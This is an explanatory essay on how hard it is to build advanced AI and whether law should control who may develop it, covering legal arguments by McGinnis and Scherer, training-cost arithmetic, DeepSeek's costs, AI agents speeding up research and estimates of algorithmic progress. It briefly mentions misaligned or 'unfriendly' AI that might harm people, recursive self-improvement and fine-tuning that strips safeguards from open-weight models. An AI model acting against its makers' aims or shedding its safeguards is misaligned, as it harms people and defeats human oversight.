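# How easy it is to develop advanced AI, and whether the law should control who may do it

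## The argument, and what it takes to build an AI model

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. Most AI systems now in wide use are built on a *model*, a very large mathematical function, stored as a computer file, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Since at least 2010, legal scholars have argued about how hard AI is to develop and what the law should do if it is easy. Some writers hold that anyone with the right expertise can do AI research with little money and no conspicuous equipment, and conclude that the law must control who may develop the most advanced kinds. Others accept the same premise but conclude that no such control could work.

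### What goes into a model

Programmers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. They build a neural network, which is a web of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and a training procedure sets the strength of each connection. These strengths are the model's *weights*. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training produces the finished weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

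*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In *pre-training*, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of this work is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Developers then use *fine-tuning* to train this base model further, either on a narrower set of examples (radiological images, say) or by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks approve. Someone who already has the weights can fine-tune a model for a small fraction of what it cost to build.

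Running a finished model, which engineers call *inference*, also takes chips. A single answer needs very little computing compared with training, although "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more. So a person who obtains the weights of a large model still needs hardware to run it, but far less than the developer needed to train it.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs to AI development. Methods are also an important input, since chips and data are of little use to a team that does not know how to train on them. The panel notes that access to *frontier models*, the most capable models in existence at a given date, increasingly helps developers build the next generation. One way to use them is *distillation*, which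 means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from leading systems. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot by itself produce a model better than the best existing one, but it can spread a capability quickly, even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret.

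These inputs differ greatly in how easily a regulator can control them. People can move abroad, and anyone can copy data and methods at almost no cost. Chips, however, are physical objects, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that large numbers of them are detectable and easy to count, that advanced training needs many of them, and that few companies supply them.

What happens to the weights after training matters as much as who trained the model. With a *hosted model*, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send it requests. The company can filter those requests, watch for abuse and block users. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them. The advantages are that a hospital or ministry can keep sensitive data in-house and that the producer cannot later withdraw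 the model. But the producer also cannot see what users do with it, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards. The United Nations panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for hosted ones.

The developer of an open-weight model may still withhold its training data and code. Outsiders can then adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use or modify the model, because they can download the weights without paying for any of the pre-training.

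### The argument in four steps

The case for controlling who may develop advanced AI runs roughly as follows.

1. AI research needs little infrastructure, so a great many people could do it, and do it unseen.
2. Some advanced AI could do great harm.
3. Voluntary restraint does not bind everyone who is able to build such AI.
4. Therefore the law must control who may develop it.

The second premise, that AI could do great harm, has gained support since the argument was first made, and it now applies to products that companies sell. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. They also describe criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. This evidence doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and the contributors to their survey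 disagree about how severe the risks may become.

The third premise is largely documented. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had started to write some of them into law. Voluntary commitments cover only the companies that make them, not other companies or groups that never make themselves known.

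Recent writers reach the fourth step in different ways. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends requiring government approval, as for drugs and nuclear reactors, with developers making a safety case before development begins. It adds that the danger from misaligned AI (AI whose aims depart from its makers' intentions) comes from research as well as development. *The Closing Window* (2026) turns the first premise into a prediction. It argues that governments may still be able to restrain AI development today, but could lose that ability as hardware spreads and companies automate their own research. Nobody knows how much spread would be too much, so the paper recommends acting early. Because this version of the argument depends on a forecast, it could hold even if AI is expensive to build now.

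### Two early statements, and where they led

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University and an opponent of control, gave an early statement of the first premise in a short essay, *Accelerating AI*. He was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up the technologies that could lead to machines with a general human capacity for thought. McGinnis thought this would be harder than nuclear disarmament. He argued that a bomb draws on relatively few technologies and requires heavy infrastructure and resources that most groups other than states lack. AI has many possible routes, research can be done in a garage, and the institutions then doing it were "no richer than colleges". If inspectors could not reliably verify a ban on bombs, he argued, they would do worse with software.

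Joy proposed an oath, like the Hippocratic oath, by which scientists would renounce dangerous AI research. McGinnis gave several reasons why it would fail. Many scientists would refuse to swear it because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments would not let their scientists keep it when computing mattered so much to defence, and private industry would pay them well to break it. Even a sincere scientist could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI. This is a good defence of the third premise, but McGinnis did not go on to the fourth. A global treaty would be unverifiable, a purely domestic ban would be hard to enforce, and unilateral restraint by the United States would give the advantage to worse governments.

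McGinnis wanted the government to pay for "friendly" AI, meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose which projects to fund, as panels do for medical research in the United States, and the programme would start small. If friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it might help to contain unfriendly AI. The proposal relies on a relaxed view of the second premise. McGinnis thought that AI need not have any drive for power, because it is not a product of biological evolution, and that programmers could fix mere indifference to human welfare. He allowed that malevolence might still emerge. His confidence about fixing indifference now looks less justified, because the United Nations panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are still lacking.

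Six years later, Scherer (2016), a practising attorney, quoted the line about colleges in the law-review article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* and said that it overstated the resources needed. Scherer argued that anyone with a fairly modern personal computer, or even a smartphone, and an internet connection could contribute to an AI project from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. Scherer called AI research *discreet* because it can go on with little visible infrastructure.

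It is also *diffuse*, meaning that people working on a single component may be far apart and may not share an employer. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that volunteers edit online. By April 2015 it had received more than 18,000 modifications. On one day that month, nine users made nineteen changes. Their profiles placed them in at least four countries, and some listed no location.

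*Discrete*, which is easily confused with *discreet*, describes the parts of a system rather than the people who build it. Different teams can design components at different times without considering each other's work, and a later developer can assemble them. Someone who improves a free library cannot know which products will use it, and a company that buys off-the-shelf software may never deal with the people who wrote it.

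Lastly, AI work is *opaque*, because a system's inner workings may stay secret and resist reverse engineering. Scherer contrasted this with a car, which has about 30,000 parts, but designers, suppliers and ordinary mechanics understand well how they interact. The people who design, supply and maintain an AI system might all miss a flaw deep inside it.

In this argument, these features all set AI apart from the hazards of the twentieth century. Nuclear technology, mass-produced goods, industrial pollution and bulk toxic chemicals all required expensive facilities, so only governments and large corporations could generate most of them. Staff had to work on site and the sites were hard to hide, so regulators had little trouble working out who was creating a risk and where. With AI, they might not know either, and a firm that disliked its country's rules could move the work abroad.

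Later in the same article, Scherer argued that although AI could be developed by scattered people out of public view, it would not necessarily happen that way. Large companies were already buying AI firms; Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in 2014. If computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and big corporations might be the only bodies able to build strong AI for many years. For frontier models, that guess has proved more accurate than the idea of individuals developing AI in a garage or a train station.

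Scherer proposed a correspondingly mild remedy. An agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban the rest. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. If an uncertified one did, its developers, sellers and operators would be strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, and the victim could recover the full damages from any one of them. The article's abstract, first posted in 2015, calls this an "indirect form of AI regulation". Companies would have a reason to seek certification without the state having to find every developer beforehand. After an injury, though, a court would still have to find someone to hold liable, and Scherer admitted that this could be difficult with so many contributors.

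Scherer conceded that if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk, something as strict as American drug approval, where nobody may sell a product until the agency has approved it, "might be necessary". Damages are little use after a catastrophe. Scherer and McGinnis stated the first premise in almost the same words, and neither called for a general ban or a licence to develop AI. Scherer's choice of remedy depended on the size of the possible harm, and McGinnis's on whether a ban could be enforced.

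### Four things that "easy" can mean

Both authors were writing about AI research in general. "Developing AI is easy" can mean at least four different things, and some of them could be true while others are false.

*Contributing to research* is easy for people with the skill, as the scikit-learn example shows. A person with a laptop can write code, find a flaw in a published method or propose a better one, all without revealing their location.

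*Training a small model* is easy too. A student can train a program that sorts photographs or catches spam on an ordinary computer, and can fine-tune a small open-weight language model on a few rented chips. Most of the fine-tuned model's ability comes from pre-training that someone else paid for, so fine-tuning it is weak evidence that the student could have built such a model alone.

The dispute gets harder when the goal is *matching last year's best model*. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, someone who wants roughly last year's best capability can often download it, which takes no research ability. Building an equivalent independently still costs real money, though distillation and techniques for spreading a training run over several sites help.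 Bengio and colleagues say that such advances increasingly let less well-resourced groups develop powerful systems.

*Training a frontier model* is hard. The same paper puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United Nations panel finds that only a handful of actors have ever done it. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The panel suggests that countries may have to pool their money, chips and talent to take part.

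Writers often switch between these without noting the difference. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which repeats the comparison with nuclear weapons, calls the entry barriers to AI "low and declining" and in the same passage puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions. That may be low compared with a nuclear programme costing billions, but it is more than someone working from a dorm room could afford. A regulator looking for a few dozen rich organisations has a very different job from one looking for everybody with a laptop.

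The second premise of the argument is mostly about the frontier, where new and possibly dangerous capabilities tend to appear first, while the evidence for the first premise comes mostly from small contributions to research. The two could be connected in two ways. An idea developed on a laptop might reduce the computing power that everyone needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favours regulating through chips, accepts that better hardware and software will erode many such controls over time. Alternatively, a capability that only a few companies can create this year might be in a free download the next. In either case, cheap access comes after the danger first appears, so much depends on the length of the delay.

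## Measuring what it takes to build a model today

A volunteer can test a new training method on a very small language model by renting chips for less than a dollar, while a company that trains a frontier model pays hundreds of millions of dollars. The same short calculation gives both prices, and it is enough to check most cost claims in the news.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Engineers give a model's size as its number of *parameters*, which for practical purposes means its weights. They count its training text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For the networks behind today's language models, a good approximation is:

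training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting multiplications and additions. When the network processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight. In "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, only the weights in use count.

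Compute turns into money like this:

cost ≈ training compute ÷ useful operations per chip-second ÷ 3,600 × price per chip-hour

The first division gives chip-seconds and the second gives chip-hours. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that is still the unit in many cost estimates, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usual for training. Real runs get perhaps 40% of that in useful operations, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The examples here assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and a rent of $3 per chip-hour.

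In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model that matched GPT-2, the language model OpenAI trained in 2019. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, which cost about $43,000. Karpathy used eight H100s for 3.04 hours, or 24.3 chip-hours, which cost about $73, roughly 600 times less. His run took about 4.3 × 10^19 operations, for which the formula predicts 30 chip-hours and $90. It used fewer chip-hours because each chip performed nearly 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, more than the formula assumes.

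"Matched" here means that the new model scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a combined measure of 22 tests. The $73 covers only the last run, not the unpaid labour that led up to it. Karpathy calls the project "a bit of an odd obsession" in his write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, and many of the improvements came from volunteers working on another free program, modded-nanogpt. Estimates of the fall in cost also differ. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, cites an estimate by the researcher Hans Gundlach that the cost of GPT-2 fell by a factor of only about 75.

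A run of 10^26 operations would be roughly two million times as large as Karpathy's. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, it would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $208 million at $3 per chip-hour. Karpathy's eight chips would take about 990 years. Finishing in three months would take around 32,000 chips running continuously. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost nearly $1 billion to buy.

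The table applies the same assumptions to some real models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published the numbers of parameters and training tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The compute figure for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's match for GPT-2 (2026) | 4.3 × 10^19 | 30 | $90 |
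| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 million | $6.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $6.8 million |
| Any run of 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 6.9 million | $21 million |
| Any run of 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 69 million | $208 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 347 million | $1.04 billion |

These prices are rough, and an error of a factor of two in either direction is normal for this kind of calculation. Epoch's own estimate for Grok 4 was about $490 million, less than half the figure in the table, which implies cheaper chips, higher utilization or both.

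The formula also covers a shrinking share of the work. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pre-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. For instance, when developers reward a model for good answers, the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, and multiplying parameters by training tokens misses most of that computation.

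### Contributing to research and training small models

The NanoGPT speedrun may be the best measure of how cheaply an outsider can contribute to AI research. It is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In an April 2026 study, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. At $3 per chip-hour, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 57 cents.

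Companies have used some of this work to train much larger models. The third record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting the weights during training that someone had tested on a few rented chips. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both large Chinese models that cost millions to train, later adopted it. This supports Scherer's claim about garages and dorm rooms.

Muon is an exception, though. The METR study sorted the records by how original they were and found that relatively simple changes accounted for about a 21-fold speedup out of the total 31-fold. One contributor got a 30% improvement by switching to a newly released software library. Techniques taken unchanged from published papers and libraries multiplied the speed by 6.7, while ideas that originated in the contest multiplied it by 1.6. Contributors became more inventive over time, as only one of the first 20 records used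 a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

An outsider with eight chips also cannot find out whether a trick works at full size. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the biggest gains in efficiency come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one of these. Such an innovation may look unremarkable in a small model, and other tricks that look excellent there may do nothing for a large one. A researcher can therefore come up with ideas and screen them cheaply, but confirming the ones that matter most can take a budget much closer to a frontier developer's.

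Training a small model from scratch costs about what Karpathy paid, and fine-tuning can cost less. In *s1* (early 2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked examples so that it would reason at length before answering. That took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, costing about $21. The Chinese company Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the base model, and the reasoning in the examples was generated by a Google model. Press reports nonetheless described the result as a rival to OpenAI's reasoning models for under $50.

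### What DeepSeek's figures cover

The same confusion arose on a larger scale with DeepSeek, the best-known case of a company catching up cheaply. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and did about as well in DeepSeek's own tests as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. DeepSeek's technical report gave a training cost of $5.576 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025, and DeepSeek later put its cost at $294,000. Many readers took one of these numbers as the cost of building a leading AI model.

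DeepSeek's figures for V3 are believable. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumed that each chip rents for $2 an hour. The table's assumptions give 2.3 million chip-hours for the same compute, which is reasonably close. Kimi K2's published figures lead to a similar cost.

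DeepSeek also stated plainly that the V3 figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Commentators dropped that qualification. A full account of the cost would have to add at least the following:

- *Experiments.* Developers try out many designs and data mixtures before they commit to a final run, and some large runs fail. DeepSeek has not published what it spent on this. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released took only a minority of that.
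- *Staff.* Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that pay and shares for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4.
- *Chips.* DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which it owned. At $30,000 each they would cost $61 million, about eleven times the notional rent for the run. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent around $1.6 billion on servers in all, though DeepSeek never confirmed this.
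- *The base model.* The $294,000 for R1 paid for turning V3 into a reasoning model. Someone starting from nothing would have to produce V3 first, and the true cost of a reasoning model is therefore at least $5.9 million on DeepSeek's own prices.

The low and high figures are both useful, but they measure different costs. SemiAnalysis's figure is closer to the cost of building a company like DeepSeek that can keep producing strong models. Someone who wants to repeat a published recipe can skip many of the experiments, rent the chips for two months and hire fewer people. Reproducing V3 this way might cost a small multiple of $6 million. People who only want to use DeepSeek's models don't need to train them, since the company published the weights of both models.

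A few million dollars is therefore good evidence of what it costs an already skilled team to match the previous year's best model, at least for 2024 and 2025, but little evidence of what it costs to be first.

### Money, developers and researchers at the frontier

Estimates of the cost of a single frontier training run have risen from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions within a few years. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware and energy for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around $40 million. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, released two years later, is $490 million. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models, so the cost of the leading systems of late 2026 is harder to estimate, but investment in data centres suggests that it has not fallen. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of such investment.

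In June 2025 Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers. During 2025 it estimated that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Both counts can only have grown since. It is uncertain whether some models near the thresholds belong in the counts, because outsiders have to infer most training compute from a company's chips, the length of the run and the model's performance.

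The first count contains surprisingly few developers, considering the price. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $21 million on the assumptions above, which thousands of companies could afford. Many of them surely have no reason to train a large model when they can rent or download one. But money can't be the whole barrier, and the rest is probably a shortage of people who know how to train such a model.

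Nobody has a good count of the people able to advance the frontier, partly because there is no agreed test of that ability. Author lists allow a crude estimate. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists roughly 200 names, and Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models lists more than 500. If a dozen developers each had a team of 200 to 500, the worldwide total would be 2,400 to 6,000. But the lists include people who prepared data or ran the machines, and they leave out academics and engineers who could do the same work if they had the chips. The number of people whose ideas advance the frontier could be much lower than this estimate, though probably many more could competently follow a published recipe.

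High pay suggests that the most skilled AI developers are scarce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's managers disputed how common such offers were. Even so, companies that offer individuals anything close to that much evidently do not believe that published papers and a large budget can fully replace them.

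### Whether AI systems can supply the expertise

If the need for skilled people is a large part of the barrier, AI systems that do research could lower it quickly. An AI *agent* is a model that can run programs, look at the results and decide what to try next. Agents might let a small group do the work of a large one. Several pieces of evidence from 2026 bear on this.

Karpathy tried it on nanochat, the program behind the $73 run, after other changes had cut the time needed to match GPT-2 to 2.02 hours. He gave an AI coding agent a smaller version of the model and left it to experiment, a set-up he called autoresearch. Over two days, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped (Fortune, 2026). gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the improvements added up and carried over to a model with twice as many layers, where they cut the training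 time by about 11%, to 1.80 hours.

This is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, but the task was close to the most favourable case for an agent. Karpathy had written the program and chosen the measure. Each experiment was short and cheap, and the agent could judge each change by a single number, the model's error on text it had not trained on. In a second round, which brought the time down to 1.65 hours, Karpathy told the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, so some of the ideas came from human volunteers. At the frontier, nobody can try 700 versions of a run that costs $200 million, and developers usually have to choose which few experiments to pay for. Testing the changes on a very small model with twice as many layers doesn't show whether they would help a model a million times as expensive.

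Of the 77 speedrun records that METR examined, four credit an AI agent alongside a human. All four were real improvements of shallow or moderate depth. One agent found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that the human contributors had missed for months. The agents were specialised research systems, each built by a team for this sort of work, not general coding assistants that anyone can subscribe to.

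METR cautions against reading too much into four records. They look much like a random sample of recent human contributions, so they can't show that agents have shallower ideas. It is also unknown how much the human partners steered the work, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the agents used. Some of the techniques may have been in the models' training data. Pre-training a small model is also only one part of building a frontier system, which requires data, post-training and the engineering to keep tens of thousands of chips working together.

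By summer 2026, agents were doing much longer jobs. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgement.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the *time horizons* of AI models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

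Models did less well on tasks without a clear right answer. The researchers asked them to design new tests of AI ability, which is typical of the work METR's own staff do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a direction for research is more like these tasks than like speeding up a program, and finding out whether the choice was right is slow and expensive.

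A 27-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for three working days. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents manage in real research, because people who build automatically scored tests tend to pick tidy tasks. Naam relies mostly on internal data from OpenAI and Google, and the OpenAI figures support the point. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%.

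So when OpenAI's researchers delegate work to agents, the agents fail more than half the time on tasks far shorter than 27 hours. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, and if they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the progress. Naam is probably right about the agents' level of performance, but their success rates at least doubled in seven months.

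Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A new developer would badly need the last two skills. As for ideas, the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays what OpenAI's specialists said about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the company's recent models. Those who worked on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. Some pre-training researchers had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said that it had suggested important ideas. Another thought that people were still better at judging which ideas were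 worth pursuing, but was not at all sure that this would last.

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up frontier research comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which gave METR access to internal data and staff interviews. The newsletter writer Zvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

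This is a large effect, but it comes mainly from AI assisting Anthropic's researchers rather than working alone. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, though its opinion changed several times as more data arrived. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

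In all these cases the people directing the agents were already experts. None of the studies gave agents to capable programmers with no experience of large training runs and measured how far they got. That experiment would best test the claim that advanced AI is easy to develop. A doubling of speed at Anthropic could even raise the barrier for everybody else, if the leading companies gain more from their agents than newcomers do. Those companies can use models they have not released and can afford to run them heavily. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The tenth of researchers who used agents most each used at least $23,000 worth a day. An outsider who wanted to replace skilled colleagues with agents on that scale would need a great deal of money.

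Anthropic's redactions are a clue to how much know-how matters. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said they were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish wrote of the risk of handing out a roadmap, and acknowledged that Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy. But if the company is right, competitors are behind partly because they lack knowledge that would fit in a report of about 100 pages and that they could use as soon as they read it.

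## Estimating how soon others can match a new capability

A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $208 million, which few organisations can pay. If such a run produces a model with a dangerous new ability, other people can get that ability by waiting until a similar model is cheap enough to train, or until somebody publishes the weights of one. The wait for cheap training depends mostly on *algorithmic progress*, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, which most estimates put between 2× and 60×. The wait for published weights is easier to measure and much shorter. In 2026 it has mostly been between four and seven months.

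### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If the computation needed for a capability falls tenfold each year, one that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a year and 10^24 in two. This rate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Researchers infer it either from the models that companies happen to have released or from experiments on small models.

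The simplest method is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to their compute plotted against release date. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. In data that Epoch AI publishes with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, GPT-4 scored 126 and was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. It was released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133 and was trained with 3.3 × 10^24. Compute fell by a factor of 6.4 in 21 months, or nearly 3× a year. This comparison somewhat understates the true rate because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

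Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025 after training with perhaps 5 × 10^26 operations. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with about 5.8 × 10^24. That is an 86-fold fall in training compute in less than seven months, a rate of roughly 3,000-fold a year. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so a later model could be more efficient without any new idea.

In December 2025, Aaron Scher fitted lines at a range of capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median slope was 16× a year, but a weighted average was about 60×, because a few very steep lines raised the average much more than the median. Anson Ho, who reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, points out that one line implied 30,000× a year. Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

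Most of the lines are fitted to only a handful of models, and developers may have tuned the later models to do well on the tests. The compute figures also usually leave out the compute that went into a teacher model, which makes distillation look like a large gain in efficiency. Someone predicting when others will match an existing model should count that gain, because those developers will have a teacher model to learn from. It should not be counted for a company trying to build the best model in the world, because that company has no better model to copy.

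Statistical models use more of the data, but they need more assumptions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this one:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that Meta trained at different sizes with the same recipe. They worked out b for other models and measured how fast it rose among the most capable ones. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

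The result depends heavily on k, which came from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and a rate of about 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a rate of about 20× a year. The rate is higher because a lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so more of the improvement must come from better methods. Across all three families, the plausible range was 1× to 50× a year.

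An older statistical study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) is the source of the widely quoted figure of 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. But the study covered only pre-training, and it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho, who co-wrote the study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

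Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what changes between one model and the next. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the standard network before the transformer, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

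The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a series of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Extending the trend to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations implied an efficiency gain of 352×. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, gave another 3.7×, and everything else they counted gave 2.6×. The combined gain was about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on scale, accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

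For small models, the total was under 100×, even allowing generously for better data and other improvements the team had not tested. If this is right, better algorithms brought enormous gains to a company that kept increasing its budget, but helped someone training small models not much more than better chips did.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters and the team projected the results to runs about 100,000 times larger. The team also did no experiments on data or post-training and covered no innovations after 2023. The history is disputed too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gains mainly to many incremental changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

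Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The case for "several times a year" is that methods with different flaws all give results consistent with it. As a check, Ho compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies gains of 2× to 5× a year.

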